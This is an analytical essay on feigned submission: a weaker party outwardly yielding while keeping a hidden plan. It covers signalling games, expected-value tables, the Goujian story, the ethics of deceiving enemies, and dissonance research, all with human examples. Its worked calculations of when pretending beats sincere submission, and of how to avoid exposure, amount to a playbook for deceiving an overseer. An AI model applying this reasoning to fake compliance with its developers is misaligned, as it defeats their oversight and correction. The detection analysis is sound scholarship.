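# Pretending to Submit to a Stronger Opponent, and How to Detect the Pretence

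## What feigned submission is, and the game theory needed to analyse it

In feigned submission, an agent outwardly yields but keeps the plan it appears to give up. For example, an employee who has quarrelled with a powerful manager apologises and agrees that she was wrong, then carries on drafting a formal complaint. She hopes the apology will stop him from watching or dismissing her before she files the complaint. Most people who apologise to the manager mean it, but some do not, and he cannot tell which from their words alone. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, supplies most of the tools for analysing both the employee's problem and the manager's.

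To feign submission, an agent must yield outwardly while still holding its plan and intending its opponent to believe the plan has been dropped.

Someone can feign submission without making a statement, for example by bowing or withdrawing an objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) separates lying, which on the traditional definition requires a statement, from deceiving, which does not. Kant's example of deceiving without a statement is someone who packs a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief. Submission can also be feigned with true statements. The employee may truthfully say that she regrets the tone of her email and leave the manager to infer the rest. The entry also notes that "deceive" is a success verb, so an act deceives only if it produces a false belief, whereas a lie that nobody believes is still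 a lie. Feigning resembles lying in this respect, because an apology can be feigned even if the manager sees through it at once.

Feigned submission requires an intention to mislead, so set phrases that both sides understand in the same way don't count. A servant who tells a caller "Madam is not at home" may expect the caller to understand that Madam does not want visitors. Similarly, a lawyer who answers a judge's ruling with "as the court pleases" is not pretending to submit if everyone in the room expects an appeal.

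An employee who yields with resentment is a harder case for the definition. She thinks her manager is a bully and says so at home, but she has thrown the draft away because she needs the job. Her submission is sincere in the sense used here, because fear and calculation can end a plan as surely as a change of heart can. Only her contrition is false, so a manager who treats her sour face as evidence of a plot will misjudge her.

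An employee who has not decided is harder to classify. She keeps the draft in a drawer and tells the manager that the matter is closed, but she does not know whether she will send it. She deceives him, because she leads him to believe something false that she does not believe herself. But she has only kept the option of filing and has no plan to do so, so she is neither feigning submission nor submitting sincerely. The manager can only treat her as a risk. If she has a 40% chance of filing, then for his purposes she is equivalent to a 40% chance of facing a feigner.

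An employee might drop a complaint in January, then take it up again in March after a new insult. Her submission in January was sincere if she meant to keep to it when she yielded. The manager sees an apology and then a complaint, just as he would from a feigner. If he estimates the share of feigners by counting broken submissions, he will count some sincere people as feigners.

### Neighbouring tactics

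In a compromise, each side gives up part of its claim and openly keeps the rest. An employee who drops her complaint in return for a transfer is hiding nothing unless she plans to file the complaint once the transfer comes through.

Appeasement is closer to feigned submission. A government appeases when it makes one-sided concessions to a challenger in the hope of avoiding or delaying a conflict, and a government that seeks delay may still plan to resist later. Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, argue that British leaders in the 1930s did not expect concessions to prevent war with Germany. In their account, the leaders believed that the balance of power had already moved against Britain by 1936, that rearmament would reverse this by the end of the decade, and that the confrontation should wait until then. On this reading, Britain made concessions while still planning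 to resist. Whether it feigned submission depends on whether it wanted Germany to believe it had given up, since a state that concedes territory while openly rearming is buying time without that pretence.

Bluffing and sandbagging misrepresent strength. In *Costly Signalling in Auctions*, Hörner and Sahuguet (2007) use "bluffing" for a weak player who poses as strong and "sandbagging" for a strong player who poses as weak, such as a bidder who values the prize highly but bids low so that a rival will bid low too. Feigned submission misrepresents an intention, and both weak and strong agents can do it. In the model of a crisis between states in Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* (2008), a strong state sometimes hides its strength by making the modest demand of a weak one. This is not feigned submission, because the state is still pressing a demand and does not claim to have dropped one.

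A feint misleads the opponent about the place or time of an attack. The standard example, recounted in *Feints* (Hendricks and McAfee, 2006), is Operation Fortitude, the Allied scheme of 1944 to make Germany expect the invasion of France at Pas de Calais. The Allies invented an army group under General Patton, equipped it with inflatable tanks and plywood aircraft, and dropped two bombs on Calais for every one on Normandy. Nineteen German divisions stayed at Calais after the Normandy landings had begun. But no German commander thought the Allies had given up on invading. Feigned submission differs from a feint because it is meant to make the opponent drop its guard altogether, not just guard the wrong place.

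The law of war makes a similar distinction. As the Ukrainian Red Cross explains in *What Is Perfidy and Why Is It Prohibited under International Humanitarian Law?*, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions permits ruses but forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy, which means inviting the adversary to trust in a legal protection with the intention of betraying that trust. The Protocol lists feigned surrender as an example. Perfidy is a narrower category than feigned submission, since the employee's apology invokes no protected status, but both involve an act, a hidden purpose and a belief that the act is meant to produce.

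### Types, beliefs and Bayes' rule

*Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) sets out the basic model. The sender has private information, called her type, that the receiver lacks. The receiver starts with a probability for each type, observes the sender's signal, revises the probabilities and then acts. Both players' payoffs can depend on the type, the signal and the action. In the office example, the employee is the sender, her type is sincere or feigning, and her apology is the signal. The manager is the receiver, who then relaxes or stays on guard.

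Bayes' rule governs the revision. Let $b$ be the base rate, the share of feigners among all who submit. Let $p_F$ be the share of feigners who send a given signal, and $p_S$ the share of sincere submitters who send it. After seeing the signal, the receiver should put the probability of a feigner at

$$\frac{b\,p_F}{b\,p_F+(1-b)\,p_S}.$$

Suppose that 30 of every 100 submitters are feigning. If all 100 say the same words, both shares equal 1 and the manager's estimate that a given submitter is feigning stays at 30%. Now suppose the apology requires a sacrifice that all 70 sincere submitters will make but only half of the feigners will. Of the 85 who make it, 15 are feigning, or about 18%, and the 15 who refuse are all feigners.

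The base rate matters as much as the size of the demand. If 60 of 100 submitters were feigning, the same demand would leave 30 feigners among the 70 who comply, or 43%. Refusal is also a less reliable sign of feigning when some sincere people refuse. If 20 of the 70 sincere submitters in the earlier example refused along with 15 of the 30 feigners, most of the people a manager punished for refusing would be sincere.

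Whether 18% is low enough depends on the stakes. Suppose that relaxing in front of a feigner does the manager four times as much harm as staying on guard against someone sincere. He should then relax only when the probability of a feigner is below 20%, so he should keep watching at 30% and stop at 18%. Donath (2011), in *Signals, cues and meaning*, makes the general point that how much dishonesty a signal can withstand depends on how much it harms receivers to believe a false signal and honest senders to be doubted.

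### Cheap talk and costly signals

The words of an apology are cheap talk, which Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, define as messages that are costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. Such messages can still be informative. In their example, a firm has a demanding job and an easy one to fill, and an applicant, Sally, knows her own ability. If she would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and the firm can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability because it pays better, she will claim high ability either way, and the firm learns nothing from her claim.

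Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a result in 1982 that covers cases between these extremes. Suppose that Sally wants the firm to think her somewhat abler than she is, but not so able that she lands in a job she cannot do. The firm cannot rely on precise claims from her, because it would discount them and she would inflate them to match. It may still be able to rely on her claims if it distinguishes only a few broad grades, since the next grade up may be too large an exaggeration to tempt her. Her claims become less precise as her interests and the firm's grow further apart.

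An employee's account of how aggrieved she feels may fit that middle case, since she and the manager both want to avoid a breakdown in their relationship. Her statement that she has dropped the complaint does not fit it, because she wants the manager to believe her whether she is sincere or feigning.

Farrell and Rabin offer two tests for statements of intention. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if the listener's belief gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. "I'm off to Eatery 2", said to a friend who wants to dine together, passes both tests. "I have dropped the plan" fails the first, because an employee who is still plotting wants to be believed at least as much as one who has given up. It also tends to fail the second, because once the manager believes it and relaxes, the employee can prepare the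 complaint more easily. Even some sincere employees have this problem, since one who gave up only because the manager was watching may lose her reason for giving up once he trusts her.

Farrell and Rabin remark that real people seem to lie less, and to question one another less, than game theory suggests they should. If a tenth of the 30 feigners could not bring themselves to apologise, 27 of the remaining 97 apologies would be false. That lowers the estimated share of false apologies from 30% to 28%, so an apology would be only weak evidence of sincerity.

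A costly signal can do better, but only if sending it is harder for a feigning person than for a sincere one. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, able workers acquire education to show employers their ability, and this works because education comes more easily to them than to less able workers. Suppose the manager's trust is worth 10 to the employee whether she is sincere or feigning, and he asks her to hand over her notes on the quarrel. If a sincere employee would lose 2 by complying, because she has no further use for the notes, and a feigning one would lose 15, because her complaint rests on them, only the sincere one will comply. If both would lose 2, both will comply, and if both would lose 15, neither will.

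So the size of the sacrifice is a poor guide by itself, and biologists have come to a similar view of animal signals. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, a mathematical model from 2023, shows that honest signals can be stable even when the honest sender sacrifices nothing, as long as dishonest senders face unfavourable trade-offs. Economists call it screening when the receiver designs the choice, as the manager does by asking for the notes.

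### Kinds of equilibrium, and repeated play

An equilibrium is a pattern of play in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's, and the receiver's beliefs match how each type of sender behaves. The receiver learns the sender's type in a separating equilibrium, where each type sends a different signal, but learns nothing in a pooling equilibrium, where all types send the same one. When messages don't directly affect either player's payoff, there is always an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message, so the sender has no reason to choose her words carefully.

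In this setting, the sincere bear the loss that separation requires. The employee who hands over her notes loses 2 that she would have kept if the manager could read her mind. In the standard model she must take this loss however rare feigners are, even at one in a thousand, a property that Sobel calls unreasonable. He suggests that with two types, and very few of the worse one, pooling may be the more plausible outcome, in which nobody takes the loss and the receiver accepts the small risk.

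Many situations fall between the two. In a mixed, or partly revealing, equilibrium, at least one type varies its behaviour, so a signal shifts the receiver's belief without making the receiver certain. The costly signal that all sincere submitters and half of the feigners send is an example. The arithmetic is the same whether half of the feigners always send it or each of them sends it half the time.

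Strictly speaking, deception needs such an arrangement, or something like it. In *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019), Sobel counts a message as deceptive if another message open to the sender would have left the receiver with more accurate beliefs. A separating equilibrium contains no deception, because the receiver ends up with accurate beliefs. A receiver who ignores messages isn't deceived either, so by this measure the 30 feigners whose apologies leave the manager's estimate at 30% have not deceived him. A feigner who pays the price does deceive him, because she lowers his estimate that she is feigning from 30% to 18%, when refusing would have revealed that she was.

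The analysis so far covers a single encounter. For opponents who may have further encounters, game theorists use a continuation probability, $w$, the chance that two players who have just met will meet again. If $w$ is constant, the expected number of further meetings is $w/(1-w)$, which is one when $w$ is 0.5, four when it is 0.8, and nine when it is 0.9. Suppose a successful pretence brings the employee a single gain of 20 but loses her good treatment worth 3 at every later meeting. Her expected loss is 12 when $w = 0.8$, so she still benefits from the pretence, but it rises to 27 when $w = 0.9$, which is more than she gains.

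## When pretending to submit is better than fighting or giving in

The employee in the office quarrel can fight her manager now, drop her complaint, or pretend to drop it. Pretending makes sense only if it is better for her than both alternatives. Expecting to lose the fight is not enough reason to pretend, because really dropping the complaint also avoids the fight and carries no risk of exposure.

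The argument for pretending has five premises:

- Open resistance now would probably fail.
- Yielding would leave the agent with the means that the plan needs.
- The opponent would relax once the agent had yielded.
- The agent's position would improve in the meantime.
- The agent could survive exposure.

Even if all five are true, they only support pretending over fighting now. Whether pretending is also better than giving in depends on how likely each outcome is and how much the agent would gain by submitting sincerely.

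### A worked example

Suppose winning is worth 100 to the agent and losing a fight is worth $-50$. If she fights now, she has a 20% chance of winning, so fighting is worth $0.2\times100-0.8\times50=-20$. Sincere submission is worth 10, because she gives up the plan but keeps her job and some peace.

To pretend, she has to keep up the act for four periods, with a 10% risk of exposure in each. Exposure costs her 40. If she stays hidden throughout, she makes her attempt with a 60% chance of winning, and that attempt is worth $0.6\times100-0.4\times50=40$. Her chance of staying hidden for all four periods is $0.9^4$, or about 0.656, so pretending is worth

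$$0.656\times40-0.344\times40\approx12.5.$$

This is slightly more than the 10 she would get by giving in. At a 15% risk of exposure per period, her chance of staying hidden falls to 52%, and pretending is worth 1.8, so she should give in.

| Risk of exposure per period | Chance of staying hidden | Worth of pretending | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 25.2 | Pretend |
| 10% | 66% | 12.5 | Pretend |
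| 15% | 52% | 1.8 | Submit sincerely |
| 20% | 41% | −7.2 | Submit sincerely |
| 30% | 24% | −20.8 | Submit sincerely |

Pretending becomes worse than sincere submission once the risk passes about 11% per period, but it stays better than fighting until the risk reaches about 29%. Between those two figures, someone who compares pretending only with fighting will choose to pretend when sincere submission would be better.

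The result is also sensitive to the other numbers. If exposure were as bad as losing the fight, with a payoff of −50, pretending would be worth about 9, and giving in would be better. Giving in would also be better if the wait raised her chance of winning to 55% instead of 60%. Since every extra period brings another risk of exposure, a fifth period of waiting is worthwhile only if it raises her chance of winning to about 66%.

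The calculation leaves out one advantage of pretending, which is that an agent who has stayed hidden can reassess her chances before she acts and quietly drop the plan if they are poor. Suppose that after four periods her chance of winning will be either 90% or 30%, with equal probability. The average is still 60%, but now she attempts the plan only in the good case and settles for the 10 from sincere submission in the bad one. This raises the value of pretending from 12.5 to about 17.4. The calculation assumes that she will still want to win by then.

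### Whether open resistance would fail

Weak parties often defy much stronger ones without having to fight. *Coercion, Survival, and War*, a study of American crises with weak states since the Second World War, reports that weak states resisted half of American attempts to coerce them, and that only half of those failed attempts ended in war. *How Coercive Diplomacy Works* (2025) reports that threats demanding a change from the target have historically succeeded only 35% of the time.

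These figures probably overstate what a typical weak party could achieve, because governments are more likely to refuse when they have reason to think a threat is empty. A threat can also fail without the target getting what it wanted. Still, an agent who assumes that refusing must lead to a fight may undervalue it. Suppose that in the worked example she refuses openly and her opponent does nothing half of the time. Refusal is then worth half of −20 plus half of whatever she keeps, so it beats pretending if what she keeps is worth more than about 45. An employee with good evidence and a union's support may do best by telling the manager that she is going to complain.

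An agent that is sure to win a fight can also have reason to submit. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's fan fiction novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Professor Quirrell tells his class that he once joined a martial arts school in Asia. After a humiliating defeat, he lost his temper and attacked his sparring partner. The master told him that he had to learn how to lose. The other students lined up to hit him, push him to the ground and insult him, and he had to beg for mercy and tell them that they were better than he was. He could have killed them all with magic, but he submitted and stayed for months of training.

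Later, in Quirrell's telling, the Dark Lord came to the same school and demanded lessons. The master refused because the Dark Lord had no patience. The Dark Lord then tortured and killed the master and all but one of the students, and left having learned nothing.

The humble pupil was the strongest fighter in the school, but he needed the master's teaching, which he could not take by force. If he had fought the master, he would have won but lost the teaching. So the premise that resistance would fail means that the agent would not achieve her goal by resisting. That can be certain even when she is sure to win the fight.

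As Quirrell tells it, the pupil hardly feigned submission. He really stopped fighting back, and everyone knew he wanted to learn. Only his praise for the other students was false. According to TV Tropes, a wiki about fiction, the novel later reveals that the Dark Lord has possessed Quirrell and is speaking through him. Some readers infer that the Dark Lord trained at the dojo in disguise, stayed angry and came back for revenge. If he already planned that revenge when he begged for mercy, his submission was feigned, and the master made a fatal mistake by accepting it.

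The story is invented, and its teller wants to persuade Harry to let older students bully him without fighting back. It shows how a stronger fighter could have reason to submit, but it is not evidence that submission works.

### Concessions that strengthen the opponent

An agent that bows or apologises can usually still do harm. Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), argued that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, "either by secret machination or by confederacy with others". But opponents often demand more than a bow, and a concession can take away what the agent needs to carry out its plan. The employee may have to hand over her notes, move away from the colleagues who saw the quarrel, or sign a statement that the manager behaved properly. By the time he trusts her, she may no longer have a viable complaint.

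In the worked example, four periods of waiting raised the agent's chance of winning from 20% to 60%. If her concessions reduced that gain by one percentage point per period, she would finish with a 56% chance, and pretending would be worth about 8.6, which is less than giving in would be worth. If they reduced it by three points per period, pretending would be worth less than 1.

A concession can also invite further demands, because it shows the opponent that pressure works. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser, 2010) uses a model of crisis bargaining to argue that this damage to a target's reputation helps explain why weak states refuse strong states' demands. A challenger that understood the damage could compensate for it by demanding less or offering something in return, and then even a target that cared about its reputation would comply. But Sechser argues that military strength creates information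 problems that make this difficult.

The objection that yielding invites further demands applies to sincere submission as well as to pretence. If new demands reduced the value of giving in from 10 to zero, pretending would be better even at a 15% risk of exposure, as long as those demands did not also damage the plan. So an agent who expects repeated demands has a stronger case for resisting early, while she still has the means. If early resistance is hopeless, she has more reason to pretend than she would against an opponent who was satisfied with one concession.

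A pretender can limit the damage by giving up pride or money while keeping what her plan depends on. This works only while the opponent doesn't know what she needs to keep.

### King Goujian's service to Wu

The best-known historical case that seems to fit the argument comes from the Chinese states of Wu and Yue. In 494 BC King Fuchai of Wu crushed the army of King Goujian of Yue, who retreated to Mount Kuaiji with his remaining troops. Henry's *Tales from Wú and Yuè* translates several accounts of the aftermath from the *Discourses of the States*, an ancient collection of historical narratives.

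In one of them, Goujian's envoy offered Fuchai treasure, women and the service of Yue's soldiers. If Fuchai refused, the envoy warned, Goujian would burn his own ancestral altars and fight to the death with his last 5,000 soldiers. Fuchai's adviser Wu Zixu wanted to destroy Yue because he thought the two states could not both survive, but Fuchai accepted the offer. Goujian took 300 men to Wu to do menial work and rode ahead of Fuchai in processions. In Yue, he encouraged marriages and births and collected no taxes for ten years. Yue destroyed Wu in 473 BC.

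In another of the accounts, Goujian repeatedly asks his minister Fan Li whether it is time to attack. When famine strikes Wu, Goujian thinks the moment has come. Fan Li tells him to wait, because the people of Wu are frightened and would fight hard together. Meanwhile, he says, Goujian should hunt and enjoy himself without neglecting the state. Henry reads this leisure as a way to mislead Wu and make Fuchai careless. Fan Li's advice also shows the value of being able to wait, since a ruler whose intentions are still hidden can put off an attack whenever the odds are poor.

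Goujian's story fits most of the premises. He could not win at Kuaiji, he kept his land and people, Fuchai turned his attention elsewhere, and Yue grew stronger. But it does not fit the premise that he could survive exposure. In the early years, Fuchai could probably have destroyed Yue if he had come to share Wu Zixu's view of it. Goujian's alternatives were bad enough to make that risk worth taking.

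It is uncertain how much of this happened. *Didactic Narrative and the Art of Self-Strengthening* (Pines, 2022) traces the story to its earliest version, in a chronicle called the *Zuo zhuan*. In that version, Fuchai spares Yue, Wu becomes absorbed in expanding northward, and Yue recovers and attacks from behind. The chronicle does not explain what Goujian did at home to bring about the recovery. Later writers filled the gap with political lessons that contradict one another. One chapter of the *Discourses* blames Fuchai's arrogance, another credits Goujian's care for his people, and a third gives most of the credit to Fan Li.

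Pines also examines a recently published account written on bamboo slips. In it, Goujian plans his revenge soon after the defeat, but Fuchai has sensible reasons for sparing him. Fuchai has lost almost half of his good soldiers, and he fears that Goujian's 8,000 remaining men will fight like cornered boars. Pines does not think this version is more accurate than the others. For example, its writers have Fuchai confuse two of his father's campaigns while talking to the man who planned one of them.

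The most elaborate retellings came centuries after the war. One is the *Spring and Autumn Annals of Wu and Yue*. Milburn (2022), reviewing an English translation, suggests that it should probably count as the first novel in Chinese, and notes that scholars still dispute its date and authorship. In the popular legend, Goujian sleeps on brambles and tastes gall so that he never forgets his humiliation. Henry, in *The Submerged History of Yuè*, considers the tale's strict truth open to doubt because it works so well as a story.

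There is fairly good evidence that Wu spared Yue and that Yue later destroyed Wu, but much weaker evidence that Goujian's humility deceived Fuchai. Fuchai may have spared Yue because he thought finishing the war was not worth it, and then neglected Yue because he wanted victories in the north. He could have done both without believing that Goujian was loyal.

Goujian's intentions are uncertain too. In the chapter that praises his care for his people, the elders of Yue ask him to avenge his defeat, and he declines at first. If he accepted his defeat at first and changed his mind later, he was not pretending when he submitted.

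A successful pretence can make later surrenders harder to trust. In the *Discourses*, when Yue was about to win, Fuchai asked for peace on the terms he had once granted Goujian. Goujian refused, though in one version he wanted to agree until Fan Li asked whether he had forgotten Kuaiji. Fuchai may have been sincere, but Goujian's own case had shown that a spared enemy could recover and win.

### Successes that people remember

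Goujian's story is famous partly because it ends in victory and because later generations found it useful. According to an essay quoted in China Heritage's *Warring States 戰國*, people referred to the story only occasionally before the late Qing era. After China's defeats in the nineteenth century, writers revived it to encourage determination in their readers. A story about a king who served his conqueror for years and then died in a failed revolt would not have suited that purpose.

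Famous successes are therefore a poor guide to the odds, because pretending can produce many success stories even when it is a bad choice on average. In the worked example with a 20% risk of exposure per period, about 25 of every 100 pretenders would win, 59 would be exposed, and 16 would stay hidden but fail in their attempt. Pretending would be worth about −7 on average, much worse than sincere submission.

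The record also leaves out pretences that nobody discovered. An official who pretends to accept an order and quietly obstructs it for years may succeed without anyone finding out. A pretender who gives up her plan looks like someone who submitted sincerely from the start. Because such cases stay hidden, nobody can calculate a general success rate by collecting examples. An agent has to estimate the risk from her own circumstances, such as how many people know about the plan, how closely the opponent watches her and how long she will have to wait.

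### Whether it is wrong to deceive an enemy

The worked example covers only the agent's gains and losses. Many people would object that deceit wrongs even an enemy, whatever it achieves. The strength of this objection depends partly on how she pretends. She might make a promise she intends to break, falsely say she has dropped her plan, or only bow silently.

The Roman statesman Cicero, in *De Officiis* (44 BC), thought that a captive who promises pirates a ransom does nothing wrong by failing to pay it, even if he swore an oath. He reasoned that a pirate is everyone's enemy, so nobody owes him good faith. But Cicero held that people must keep faith with a lawful enemy. He praised the Roman general Regulus, who, according to tradition, swore to return to captivity in Carthage and went back to face torture and death. By this standard, Goujian owed Fuchai whatever he had promised him, sincerely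 or not, because Fuchai was a king at war, not a pirate.

Cicero also rejected attempts to get around an oath by a trick. He condemned a Roman prisoner whom Hannibal had released on a promise to return. The man went back to the camp at once, pretending that he had forgotten something, and then claimed that this return had fulfilled his promise. Cicero would have little sympathy for an employee who worded a false apology so that every sentence was literally true, unless he thought she had no more duty to keep faith with her manager than with a pirate.

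That exception is hard to apply fairly, since anyone under threat has a motive to see her opponent as a pirate. It may also harm later captives, because pirates who learn that nobody keeps a promise to pay ransom have less reason to release anyone who makes one.

Hobbes came to the opposite conclusion, that promises made from fear are binding in a state of nature, where no government exists to enforce agreements. Someone there who promises a ransom for his life must pay it, because he has received his life in return. Likewise, a weaker prince who makes a disadvantageous peace with a stronger one out of fear must keep it unless some new and just cause of fear arises. The fear that led him to agree is no excuse, because he already knew about it when he promised.

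Elsewhere Hobbes called force and fraud "the two cardinal virtues" of war. This is compatible with a duty to keep agreements if the fraud takes place before any agreement. A ruler may mislead an enemy during a war, but once he has accepted his life in return for peace, he must keep the peace. Hobbes made an exception for self-defence. A promise not to resist force by force is always void, since nobody can give up the right to save himself from death, wounds or imprisonment. So Goujian could have fought back if Fuchai had later come to kill him, but he could not plan a war of revenge merely because he resented the terms.

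One reply to Hobbes is that the victor created the danger he offers to save his victim from, so treating the promise as binding rewards him for making threats. Hobbes himself left room for a different answer for people living under a government. He wrote that a person who promises money to a thief must pay until the civil law releases him, and a legal system can refuse to enforce promises made under duress. The employee may therefore have no legal duty to keep a promise that her manager extracted by threats. This does not settle whether she may make the promise while already intending to break it.

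Immanuel Kant gave the strictest answer in a 1797 essay, which argued that a person must not lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. Kant thought a lie weakens the trust in people's statements on which all contracts depend, so it wrongs humanity in general even when it does the listener no injustice. He was replying to the French writer Benjamin Constant, who held that people owe the truth only to those who have a right to it. On Constant's view, a manager who uses threats to stop a justified complaint has no right to know whether the employee still plans to file it.

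The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued in 1986 that one of Kant's tests would permit a lie to the murderer at the door. An action passes that test if it would still achieve its purpose when everyone in the same situation did the same. A murderer who hides his purpose assumes that the person at the door does not know he is a murderer, so he would still believe the answer he got even if everyone who recognised a murderer lied. This defence is less helpful to most people who pretend to submit. A ruler who openly threatens people knows that they have a reason to lie, and if they all pretended to submit, he would stop believing anyone who submitted.

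Kant was less strict about conduct than about statements. He held that a man who packs a bag as if for a journey, in order to catch a thief, does not lie, because onlookers have no right to a declaration of his plans. An employee who stops arguing and lets her manager conclude that she has dropped her complaint might have a similar defence, but she would lose it if she told him so. The obvious objection is that the manager ends up with the same false belief either way, and that she intended him to have it.

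An agent who regards deceit as bad but sometimes justified can subtract its badness from the value of pretending. In the worked example, pretending is better than giving in by only 2.5, so she should give in if she thinks deceiving her opponent is as bad as losing 3. Kant held that no gain could make up for a lie, so an agent who agreed with him would have to resist openly, keep silent or give in.

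## Whether the plan survives the pretence

An agent who obeys for long may no longer be willing or able to carry out her plan when her chance comes. She may have come to share her opponent's view, lost touch with the people who would have helped her, or served her opponent in ways that she cannot undo. In the worked example, where pretending was only slightly better than giving in, a 13% chance that after four periods she will no longer want to win is enough to make giving in better, because she may have risked exposure for nothing.

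### Coming to believe the act

Psychologists study this risk with a method called induced compliance. They get people to say something they do not believe, then ask them what they think. In the best-known experiment, *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959), 71 male students at Stanford spent half an hour filling and emptying a tray of spools and another half hour giving pegs quarter turns. The experimenter then offered some of them $1 or $20 to tell the next participant, who was really a student hired for the part, that the tasks had been fun. An interviewer later asked the men how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5. The average rating was −0.45 among men who had not been asked to lie, −0.05 among those paid $20, and +1.35 among those paid $1.

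Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance had predicted this pattern. He held that people feel discomfort when two of their thoughts clash, such as "the tasks were dull" and "I said they were fun", and that good reasons for having said it reduce the discomfort. If $D$ is the total weight of the thoughts that clash with the statement, and $C$ the total weight of those that fit with it, the dissonance depends on

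$$\frac{D}{D+C}.$$

Suppose $D$ is 4. A weak reason for lying, worth 1, gives a ratio of 0.8, while a strong one, worth 12, gives 0.25. A man paid $20 knew why he had lied, while a man paid $1 had a poor excuse but could feel better by deciding that the tasks had been fairly enjoyable.

Threats count as reasons in this theory just as payments do. So an employee who apologised because her manager looked hurt is more likely to adopt his view than one who apologised to keep her job. An employee determined to feign submission should change her view least, because her plan gives her another reason to lie.

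The experiment is weak evidence for such advice because each average comes from only 20 men. Festinger and Carlsmith also excluded 11 men, seven of them from the $1 group. Some of the 11 had refused the money or told the woman the truth, and excluding people who resist can make the rest look easier to change.

Later experimenters mostly varied people's freedom to refuse instead of their pay. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this version on 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Most laboratories used a proposal to raise tuition fees. Two groups had up to five minutes to write arguments for the increase, which they believed a university committee would read. The experimenters reminded one group that they could refuse and simply told the other to begin. A third group, also free to refuse,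 suggested other topics for the committee. After exclusions, the main comparison covered 3,822 students. All ratings below use a scale from 1 to 9.

| Group | Felt free to refuse | Support for the policy afterwards | Change since an earlier survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, reminded they could refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Argued for the policy, told to begin | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
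| Wrote on other topics, reminded they could refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

Feeling free to refuse made no detectable difference to the students' opinions. Arguing against their own view shifted their opinions by about half a point, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with students who wrote on other topics. These students still strongly opposed the policy after arguing against their own view.

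It is unclear why they shifted. Students who argued for the policy felt more conflicted than the others, as dissonance theory predicts. But in the group reminded that they could refuse, those who felt most conflicted were the least favourable to the policy afterwards. Vaidis and colleagues also consider a simpler explanation, that people who think up arguments for a position may persuade themselves. Festinger and Carlsmith describe earlier experiments in which people who improvised a speech changed their opinions more than people who read out a prepared one. If self-persuasion is the cause, the employee would be safer signing the manager's statement than writing her own account of why he was right.

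None of this shows what happens under serious threats. Critics of the replication pointed out that the students who were told to begin still felt moderately free. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) reply in *When Replication Fails* that people in the equivalent groups of nine earlier studies reported feeling even freer, and that researchers still took those results as support for the theory. That is a fair answer, but neither side has tested people who would lose their jobs by refusing.

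The students also wrote for only a few minutes, while a pretender may have to keep up her act for years. Small shifts might add up over that time, or they might fade between performances. The commentary *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* discusses research outside the laboratory on military conscription and fraternity hazing, where people comply for longer and give up more. But conscripts and fraternity pledges are not usually hiding a plan to defeat the people they obey. A shift of half a point is unlikely to change the mind of an employee who is set on filing her complaint, but it could sway one who has drafted a complaint and not yet decided whether to file it.

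Some feigners may therefore become sincere without the manager ever detecting them. If 30 of every 100 submitters start out feigning and a fifth of those lose interest in their plans, 24 are still feigning. If Festinger was right about pressure, a manager who wants feigners to become sincere should use no more pressure than he needs to get the apology.

### Losing sight of allies

People who share a grievance can help one another remember it. The political scientist James C. Scott made such private talk central to his book *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990). *Analyzing peasant consciousness* (2009) explains that he used the term "public transcript" for the open dealings between subordinates and those who dominate them. The "hidden transcript" is what subordinates say and do where the powerful cannot see them. *Thought Provokers* quotes Scott as writing that "the more menacing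 the power, the thicker the mask." A manager who frightens his staff will therefore learn very little from all the respect they show him.

In *Dans le dos du pouvoir*, Chantraine (2008) describes Scott's view that people under a tyranny mostly keep quiet in public and resist in secret. Scott did not think that the powerful usually win over the people they dominate. If he is right, an employee who can complain about the manager over a drink with trusted colleagues has a good chance of holding on to her plan.

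But each colleague she confides in might give her away. If she tells five people, and each has a 3% chance per period of letting something slip, her total risk of exposure is 14% per period. In the worked example, that alone would make giving in the better choice. If she tells nobody, she avoids this risk, but she has to maintain her plan without help and cannot find out who would join her.

The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, examines what happens when a whole population is in this position. He calls it preference falsification when people publicly support something other than what they would choose in a secret ballot. In his model, a person who privately prefers $x$ and publicly declares $y$ gets

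$$V(y\mid x)=R(y)+N(y\mid x).$$

Here $R$ is the value of the reputation the declaration earns, and $N$ is the value of being true to oneself, which falls as $y$ moves away from $x$. Supporting a side earns a better reputation when more people support that side. People who hate the government may therefore praise it while the opposition looks small, then change sides once enough others have.

Most people who falsify their preferences have no plan, so they are not feigning submission in the sense used here. But someone who is feigning submission and needs their help has to know how many of them there are.

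*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) assigns each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before he or she will. Suppose ten people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The first revolts alone, the second joins because one person has revolted, the third joins because two have, and eventually all ten are in revolt. If the second person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first would still revolt, but no one would join because everyone else would be waiting for at least two others.

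Granovetter, who used a crowd of 100, expresses the process as

$$r_{t+1}=F(r_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the share of people who have joined by step $t$ and $F(r_t)$ is the share whose thresholds are no higher than that. In the first group of ten, the number in revolt goes from 1 to 2 to 3 and on to 10. In the second group it goes to 1 and stays there.

The two groups have almost the same average threshold, 4.5 in the first and 4.6 in the second, but an observer who saw only the outcomes would probably describe ten rebels in the first and a lone troublemaker among nine loyal citizens in the second. Yet the second group is close to a full revolt. If a false rumour persuaded everyone that two people had already revolted, the two with thresholds of 2 would join, and the others would follow one by one.

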